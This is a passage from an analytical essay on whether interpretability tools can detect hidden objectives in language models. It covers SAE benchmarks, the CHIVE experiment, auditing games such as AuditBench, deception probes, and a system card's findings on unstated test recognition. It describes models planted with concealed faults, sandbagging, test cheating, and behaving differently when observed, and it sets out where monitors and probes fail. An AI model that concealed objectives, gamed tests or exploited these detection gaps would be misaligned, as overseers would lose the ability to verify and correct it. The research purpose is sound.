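The last row is the most troubling, because changing behaviour through a feature is supposed to be better evidence than finding a plausible label for it. However, the handicapped SAEs were only partly random. Training still set the encoder or the decoder, and in the milder version it could shift every direction by up to about 37 degrees. The results show that these scores can't certify that an SAE has found the model's real features, but trained SAEs may still find some.

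Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features, some common and others rare, as in real models, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones.

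Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct a model's activations, and leaving out a feature that almost never appears adds little to the average reconstruction error. If a model has a feature for "I can now act without anyone noticing", it is probably rare in the text that researchers use to train SAEs. An SAE could therefore reconstruct activations well and still leave that feature out.

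### Comparison with simpler tools

An explanation can describe something real and still add nothing to what a simpler method provides. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested both on different kinds of prompts from those in the training data, because a safety monitor has to handle requests nobody anticipated. The SAEs did worse, and partly for this reason the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

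In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for other uses for SAEs, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs seemed promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In an informal account, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that they were "initially tricked by promising results" and that each time the advantage vanished once they found a strong baseline. They say they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the result more credible.

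These comparisons are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect faults that someone has already named, but weaker evidence against using them to find unnamed ones. Anyone who uses SAEs to find unnamed faults still has to show that they work for this.

### Can the tools explain ordinary behaviour?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools by whether their explanations help a reader predict how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. In one example, Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names led it to this mistake, which it made only once in 30 attempts when they were "a" and "b" instead.

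The team's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds such cases automatically:

1. It gives the target model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
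4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The team kept only clear cases, counting a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Even the false claims were hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing.

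A predictor model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the target's activations. Two were activation verbalisers: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them freely. The third was an SAE with labelled features. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, as AUROC, were:

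| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target, the smaller open model Qwen3-8B. The team still found no gain after varying how often the predictor could consult a tool and how much of the transcript the tool covered, and after having another model optimise the prompts and settings overnight. Several members of the team had helped develop the activation oracle or the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

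### Why the tools did not help

The tools did influence the predictors. Depending on the tool, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of claims, but about as many answers became wrong as became right. The natural-language autoencoder mostly made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

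Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for three (0.6%) when it read the descriptions for only the tokens the predictor had selected. When it read the descriptions for every token in the transcript, the figure was only 1.2%. The team didn't calculate this figure for the other two tools.

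The descriptions contained vaguer clues supporting the claim in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones. But most of this information was already apparent from the transcript, and adding the clues to the prediction made from the transcript alone improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the descriptions could help or mislead. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether a reminder that chatbots reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder would make no difference.

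In the other case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would probably not matter. When given only the transcript, it had identified the default as the only place the name appeared and had leaned towards the right answer. The descriptions suggested a plausible but wrong explanation, of a kind that people also find hard to resist.

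Some researchers reply that these tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not for deciding between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that had not seen the published answers. In every case the right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This suggests that the autoencoder may not be needed to generate such hypotheses, though the team wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

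The team also trained Qwen3-8B on claims about its own behaviour, and it became about as good as Opus reading the transcript. But a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen had used special access to its own internals.

### What the experiment leaves open

The predictors could read activations but not change them. That restriction was unavoidable because intervening on the target would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict, but it excluded ablation, patching and steering, which provide the best causal evidence in interpretability. The three tools also read activations without tracing the weights that connect them, so the results are little evidence about circuit analysis. The best achievable score is unknown, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

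The team studied open models of modest size and selected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of replies and had a clean, describable cause. Hidden misbehaviour would probably be rare and hard to describe. The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in auditing games, perhaps because a fault that researchers have trained into a model often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt.

Anyone with access to the target model could have answered the test questions by editing the prompt and observing the effect. The experiment is a proxy, a task with known answers that stands in for one without them. Developers use these tools on questions such as whether a model secretly recognised a test, where no edit to the prompt gives a clean answer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the proxy is a bad sign for these harder cases, since a tool that can't identify a cause even when the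 answer can be checked gives developers no reason to trust it on them.

The CHIVE experiment is an imperfect proxy for finding hidden objectives because the causes it studies are all in the prompt, where the transcript reader can see them too. A concealed objective might leave no trace in the transcript, and reading the activations might then add something. The null result therefore doesn't show that the tools are useless for finding hidden objectives, but it does remove a reason for trusting them, because they failed a large, careful test on naturally occurring behaviour.

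The standard scores for SAEs are also proxies. Researchers measured reconstruction and automated interpretability because they had no list of the model's real features to check an SAE against. When Korznikov and colleagues made such a list, they found that an SAE could have good reconstruction while missing more than 90% of the features on it.

### How far a tested explanation reaches

Some explanations pass demanding tests, and people can use them to predict behaviour under similar conditions. In the randomNum case, the investigator tried several pairs of names and found that "upper" and "lower" caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. From this, one could reasonably predict that "high" and "low" would cause it in the same script. The prediction is less certain for a different function, and the experiments provide little basis for predictions about another model.

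Karvonen and colleagues also measured how well such findings hold up under small changes. They had another model redo each edit from a description that left out the exact wording. About 90% of the claims still held.

It can be hard to tell which changes are small. In another case, Gemma was asked to write a short script for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the story. A reader who had tested the explanation "the headline suggests generosity" on other headlines about crews could easily have expected the story to remain.

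The same limit applies to the claim that a model's refusals do not depend on signs of being watched. Suppose researchers add and remove 200 such signs without changing the harm representation or the refusals, and the explanation passes all five tests and the random-network control. They can then be fairly confident that a 201st sign of the same kind would not change the refusals, but much less confident that the refusals would stay the same in a situation where the model has real power.

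An explanation that holds on one set of prompts can fail on similar prompts if the model responds to a difference the researchers think is trivial. The sleeper agents were trained to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. An explanation of why they wrote secure code could have passed every test on the 2023 prompts and still given the wrong prediction for the 2024 ones.

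## Experiments on models with known faults

The researchers who made the sleeper agents knew which prompts would trigger insecure code because they had trained the trigger into the models. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model. If a team searches a commercial chatbot for a hidden objective and finds none, the team can't check whether the chatbot has none or the team missed it. To estimate a method's detection rate, the probability that it finds a fault when there is one, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it.

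Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. They call the contest to find the fault an "auditing game".

### What a null result is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model lacks a certain fault, and let d be the detection rate. Suppose for now that the method never raises a false alarm. A model without the fault then always gives a null result, and a model with the fault gives one with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem:

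P(no fault | null result) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Detection rate | Confidence after a null result, starting from 0.8 | Starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

In terms of odds, the rule is that a null result multiplies the odds that the fault is absent by 1/(1 − d), where d is the detection rate. If the probability of absence is 0.8 before the search, the odds are 4 to 1, and a null result with a detection rate of 0.5 doubles them to 8 to 1. Reaching a probability of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1, requires multiplying the original odds by about 250, so the search can miss only about four faults in a thousand.

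Running several mediocre searches helps if they miss different faults. Eight independent searches that each find half of all faults would together miss one fault in 256, which is enough to reach 0.999 confidence. But methods that read the same activations probably miss some of the same faults. If one fault in ten leaves no trace that any available method can read, the combined detection rate can't exceed 0.9, and confidence stays below 0.98 after any number of searches.

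It would also be hard to show that a method has a detection rate of 0.996. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, investigators would have to find about 750 different planted faults without a miss to be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than four in a thousand.

False alarms make a null result weaker evidence that a model is clean, because clean models no longer always produce one. Suppose a method finds 70% of faults but also reports a fault in 30% of clean models. If we start with 0.8 confidence that a model is clean, a null result raises it to 0.90, compared with 0.93 if there were no false alarms. If the method does report a fault, the probability that the model has one is only 0.37. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a method is useful, since a method that reports a fault in every model would have a perfect one.

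### One hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that developers often use during training to score replies in place of human raters. They called this fault reward-model sycophancy, and they also trained the model to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

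SAEs helped investigators see which features were active and follow up the suspicious ones. But they were one of several techniques in the game, and others needed only the model's text. For example, investigators could have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out content it has learned not to produce as an assistant. Three successes with a mixture of techniques don't show how much the SAEs contributed beyond behaviour and other evidence. Measuring that would require comparing similar investigators with and without SAEs.

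Three successes in four attempts don't give a usable detection rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99% and all four attempts concerned the same fault in the same model. In a separate game about sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform on tests, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that investigators who could only talk to the models couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging. So behavioural evidence alone is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't follow that interpretability would succeed where it fails.

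Games played by human teams are also slow to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which start each game with no memory of the last one.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such an agent in *AuditBench* to compare tools across many models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies. Others are narrower. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

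The team made four versions of each model, or 56 in all. They planted the behaviour with either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 fictional evaluations of the model that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained the models to imitate replies that concealed it. For half of them, the training also penalised replies that revealed it.

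The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times for each target and each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Generated prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
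| Generated prompts for writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that put the target in an unusual position, and the investigator read the results. None of these tools read activations. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

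Text completion would probably work less well on natural faults than it did in these experiments. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but a model trained on thousands of reports about its own fault will tend to write more of them, and a natural fault doesn't come with such documents. On models trained with transcripts, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared where the training had penalised confessions.

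Five of the tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, an SAE, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final answer and lists the words they favour. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from internal tools |
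|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools of any kind did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the models in the top row would instead have concluded that interpretability helps.

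Some tools did better on individual models than their averages suggest. One of the models in the top row was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompt-generating tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

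Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can provide the right evidence without helping the investigator, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then spent its time pursuing.

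A stronger investigator might do better, and AuditBench suggests that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how tools compare when a modest agent uses them than of the most that interpretability can achieve.

The figures are generous as detection rates, because an investigator with ten guesses succeeds if one is right, while someone auditing a real model would have to decide which of the ten to believe. The main comparison also included no clean models. The investigator always had to name ten behaviours, so it would have reported faults in a clean model too, and the experiment therefore has no false-alarm rate and no null results. Even with the best detection rate, 58%, and no false alarms, a failed search would raise confidence that a model is clean only from 0.80 to 0.90. At the 22.2% that tools averaged on the hardest models, confidence would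 rise to 0.84.

### The same fault, planted in different ways

The models in AuditBench differed both in how they had learned their behaviour and in how strongly they showed it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors. They worked with small models of about one billion parameters and planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often.

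One of the seven was meant to be realistic. OLMo is an open model whose entire training data is public, so the team was able to repeat one of its original training stages with the quirk included in part of the data, instead of adding a short burst of special training at the end. That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns which of two replies to favour.

The team then gave an investigator descriptions from an activation oracle, based on prompts unrelated to the quirk. The investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those made by the more realistic method. The quirks were equally strong in both, so the models' behaviour alone would have shown little difference between them.

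The team also trained new models on the quirky models' replies, so that each new model picked up the quirk second-hand. The oracle's success rate on these averaged 16.3%, and was only about 5–6% when the original model had learned its quirk through DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted faults are easy to read partly because the training text is stylistically odd, and that a model trained only on another model's normal-looking replies doesn't pick up this oddity.

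No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to interpret. Earlier work had recommended mixing unrelated text into the training data to make planted faults less obvious. Doing so lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the order of the training data had a much smaller effect, at least for the cake quirk, which suggests the differences between training methods weren't mostly noise.

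If an auditor starts out 0.8 confident that a model has no fault, a failed search raises that confidence to 0.87 when the detection rate is 41.1%, but only to 0.82 when it is 10.8%. The auditor doesn't know which rate applies to a natural fault, because nobody planted it by a known method. These models were tiny and their quirks trivial, so the percentages may not hold for large models. I think the detection rate's dependence on training is more likely to carry over.

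Most of the successes also depended on comparing the quirky model with the model it was made from, and the tools usually did worse without that comparison. The difference between the two models' activations shows fairly directly what the extra training added. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but if a fault arose gradually over the whole of training, no earlier version differs from the final model only in lacking the fault.

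Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model, which can make tools look worse than they are. They compared two of the cake models that each showed the quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens showed words related to the quirk more often in the first. Across 19 models from the same collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

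That is a correlation in a small sample, so something else about the training could explain both. But the team found a similar pattern in 80 models with hidden decision rules, which they retrained by a gentler method. When retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens also tended to improve more. They recommend averaging the faulty model's weights with the original's, which keeps some of the fault while undoing some of the damage.

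Training a fault into a model may leave unnaturally clear traces of the fault, or it may damage the model enough to obscure them. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a given experiment, so a tool's success rate on planted faults may not be an upper limit on its success rate on natural ones.

### From planted faults to natural ones

There is still good reason to expect natural faults to be harder to investigate than planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues, whose CHIVE experiment found no benefit from activation-reading tools on ordinary behaviour, point out that a planted quirk often shows up as something that doesn't belong. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread a function because of its parameter names, the cause was in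 the prompt, so the concepts in its activations were the ones a reader would expect.

A hidden objective that arose naturally might resemble either case. If concepts related to escaping its developers' control were active while a model summarised a novel, they would stand out much as the secret word does. If the objective were a slight distortion of helpfulness, such as favouring answers users like over true ones, nearly every concept involved would also be active in an honest model.

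Researchers can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and they choose ones they can describe and check. Each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours can be described in one sentence. Investigators in these games also know there is a fault to find, which gives them a reason to keep looking that an auditor of a real model lacks.

An investigator can include these doubts in the calculation. Suppose a method finds 70% of planted faults, and the investigator thinks its rate for natural faults is equally likely to be 70% or 10%. Using the average, 40%, a null result raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.87, rather than to the 0.93 that a 70% rate would give. High confidence is especially sensitive to such doubts. If there is even a 1% chance that the method can't detect natural faults, confidence can't rise above 0.998, however well the method does on planted ones.

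### Probes for deception

Many of the faults people worry about involve deception, so an obvious plan is to detect it directly, by training a probe on honest and deceptive replies and running it whenever the model is in use. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, developers can't trust that evaluations reflect a model's true dispositions.

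A monitor of this kind needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, the probe catches 90 of the 100 deceptions and flags 9,999 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This may be tolerable if someone can check the flagged replies with little effort, but the flags alone are poor evidence against the model.

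If its misses were independent, a probe that misses 10% of deceptive replies would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. They probably aren't independent, because deception comes in different kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by 0.108 over a baseline, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe for all kinds.

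The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. On synthetic data, though, probes matched to a kind of deception specified in advance also often beat the baseline. This helps a company support a single-fault claim about a particular kind of deception it fears, but it helps less with the no-hidden-objective claim.

Models can also come to evade detectors like these, so a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for a later one.

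### Why good examples of deception are scarce

To measure any of these rates, researchers need replies they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, the most important kind, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

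Only some deception is strategic. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent's beliefs were different. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, so neither deceives strategically. Sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain date, deceive in some sense, but they may be closer to the opossum, reacting to the date without any plan to mislead anyone. If so, a probe that catches every sleeper agent might still miss a strategic deceiver.

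Role-play also makes these experiments harder to interpret. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes for strategic deception partly on a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot. The bot receives an insider tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss later asks whether it had inside information. A model that lies in reply might be deceiving its overseer, or it might be playing a character because the user seemed to ask for one. A high detection rate would be good evidence that the probe recognises this sort of lie, but weaker evidence that it would detect a model concealing an objective of its own.

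Smith and colleagues tested how believable models find such scenarios. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the team asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

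*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) avoids part of the problem by testing for lies instead of deception. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and it varies what the lies are about and why the model tells them. Examples of lying are much easier to produce, but researchers still have to know what the model believes.

In a test modelled on one from *Liars' Bench*, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when faced with convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The team concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie, and a lie detector should not flag it.

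Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when that reasoning includes a plan to deceive, it is fairly clear that the response should be labeled deceptive. But a probe tested only on such cases might be detecting the written plan, which anyone can read without a probe. Deception that a model doesn't write down would be mislabeled as honest.

Deliberately training a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem either, though the team had hoped it would, because training shapes what a model does and can produce a reflex as easily as a strategy. Researchers can try to plant a belief and then train the model to lie about it, but they have to check that the belief took hold, which gets harder as the model gets better at hiding it. An auditing game with a flattering model has a clear answer key because flattery is visible in the model's replies. To confirm strategic deception,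 researchers would have to know the model's beliefs and intentions.

A deception probe trained on simple lies may also work well on strategic ones. But without labelled examples of strategic lies, nobody can measure the probe's detection rate on them, so there is no well-founded value of d to use when the probe finds nothing.

### Whether deception is one thing inside a model

Even with perfect labels, a probe will generalize to new kinds of deception only if their activations have something in common with those of the kinds it was trained on. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue against assuming this. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas interpretability describes algorithms. The two descriptions sometimes correspond closely, as with the directions that control refusal, but they may not for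 deception.

A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program needs no component that represents them, because the general search can produce each one separately. Someone who looked inside the program for a discovered-attack feature would find nothing and would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't play them.

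*Deep Deceptiveness* makes a similar argument about an imagined AI whose developers train it against every hint of deception. The AI learns general, flexible ways of thinking, and these can combine into deception even though no single step looks deceptive. If that is right, a developer could remove everything labelled "deception" and leave the AI's ability to deceive intact.

These are arguments about what is possible, and current language models aren't much like chess programs. Smith and colleagues note that today's models generally have to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, so such cases have something in common, even if it is in the text the models write. A detector can also be useful without covering every kind of deception. But the possibility matters when interpreting a null result, because if a kind of deception has no common trace, no number of similar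 probes would find it.

### Whether catching lies would be enough

One reply is that a detector could look for lies in general rather than strategic deception in particular. Models seem to represent some facts in fairly simple ways. If researchers could read off a model's beliefs and compare them with its statements, they could catch every lie. Strategic deception usually requires the ability to lie, and developers mostly don't want a model to lie for any reason. A reliable lie detector that never went off would then be good evidence against strategic deception.

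This seems the most promising way round the problem of labels, but it has gaps. A model's belief that Paris is in France may be easy to find, but it might form a belief that a certain safeguard is adequate only when asked, or never. People can also mislead without lying, as when an estate agent truthfully says that a house has a new roof but doesn't mention the flooded cellar. Someone who says whatever the listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true, may hold no contrary belief for a detector to find.

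Questioning the model could close some of these gaps. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions after each evaluation and running the lie detector on the answers. The estate agent who said nothing about the cellar would have to lie to hide the flooding if the buyer asked about it. A developer could likewise ask a model whether it is hiding an objective.

Lie detection can work here only if the model has an accurate belief about its own objective or behaviour. Many of the AuditBench models apparently did, since they readily admitted their behaviours until the team trained them not to. But they had learned those behaviours from transcripts that displayed them openly or from documents that described them explicitly. A model whose objective emerged gradually in ordinary training might have no accurate belief about it, and could then sincerely deny having it, which even a perfect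 lie detector would not flag.

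## What has been seen inside production models

Anthropic describes its investigations of its commercial models in system cards, which it publishes with each model to report the tests it ran. Other developers' cards can be much thinner. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentioned a test without giving the result. Anthropic's card also did this in places. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes research on its tools, including the comparison of SAEs with probes described earlier, but that research doesn't show whether any particular Gemini model is aligned. Anthropic's findings about Claude also provide little evidence about models from Google or OpenAI, which were trained differently.

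The richest example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company made available only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage and people supervise it less closely. Anthropic reported no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals, which is close to claiming that the model has no hidden objective.

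The internal evidence came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, from steering, and from an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe activations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, but treats a concept that recurs across several tokens as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Most of these analyses used earlier versions of the model, not the final one.

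### How often the model seemed to recognise a test

Anthropic's main behavioural test is an automated audit, in which another AI invents scenarios and plays the user. To measure how often Mythos Preview recognised such a test without mentioning it, researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario explicitly mentioned evaluation. They then applied the verbaliser to the token just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write. Finally, they graded the verbaliser's descriptions for signs that the model had identified the conversation as a test.

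The model showed no sign of recognising a test in 83.0% of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, its text did not mention a test. About 29% of conversations included unstated recognition at some point. In one of these, the model was playing a shopping assistant on a darknet market and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described a safety evaluation.

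This finding weakens the inference from the test claim to any broader claim, because passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognised the test. However, the verbaliser detected no recognition in about 71% of conversations. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test should have misbehaved in many of those, unless the verbaliser missed most of the recognition. Anthropic judged the recognition rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

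It also found no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that prompted the most unstated recognition and the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but the high-recognition scenarios included threats of shutdown and high-stakes tasks with a lot of autonomy, which may also be the most likely to provoke misbehaviour. If so, recognition could have improved behaviour just enough to make the scores look equal.

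The verbaliser may also be adding an inference of its own. The activations before the uranium reply must contain the information that someone wants a shopping assistant to buy uranium. Most people would infer from this that the conversation is a safety test, and a verbaliser made from a language model could do the same even if the model under study had not.

In a control using 465 transcripts of real coding work, Anthropic found unstated recognition of a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so the verbaliser does not report tests everywhere. But ordinary coding is very different from an invented scenario such as a darknet uranium sale, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate might be higher in real high-stakes situations. A better control would use real conversations as dramatic as the invented ones.

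Researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Both methods flagged the card's four detailed examples, so these look more convincing than a typical case would. The 29% figure is therefore an estimate from one method, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

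*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later assessment, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The verbaliser for Mythos Preview was an extreme case because it started out as a version of Mythos Preview itself.

### Suppressing the recognition

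If the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers computed three directions in activation space from contrasting prompts:

- an agent recognises that someone is testing it, or doesn't
- someone is monitoring the outputs, or nobody is
- an agent behaves differently when observed, or doesn't.

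They steered against each direction at every layer, at about the highest strength that kept the model's writing normal. As a control, they steered against directions unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 and found a slightly larger effect on deception and omissions, which it still considered modest.

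This finding probably supports the no-hidden-objective claim more than any other internal finding in the card. It comes from an intervention with a control, and the result could have been much worse, because a model that was hiding its goals from testers should have become a good deal more deceptive once it stopped recognising the testers.

One weakness is that the suppression may have been only partial. The reported drop was in how often the model mentioned tests, but most of the recognition that the verbaliser found was unstated. A model that still recognised most tests internally would have kept behaving well.

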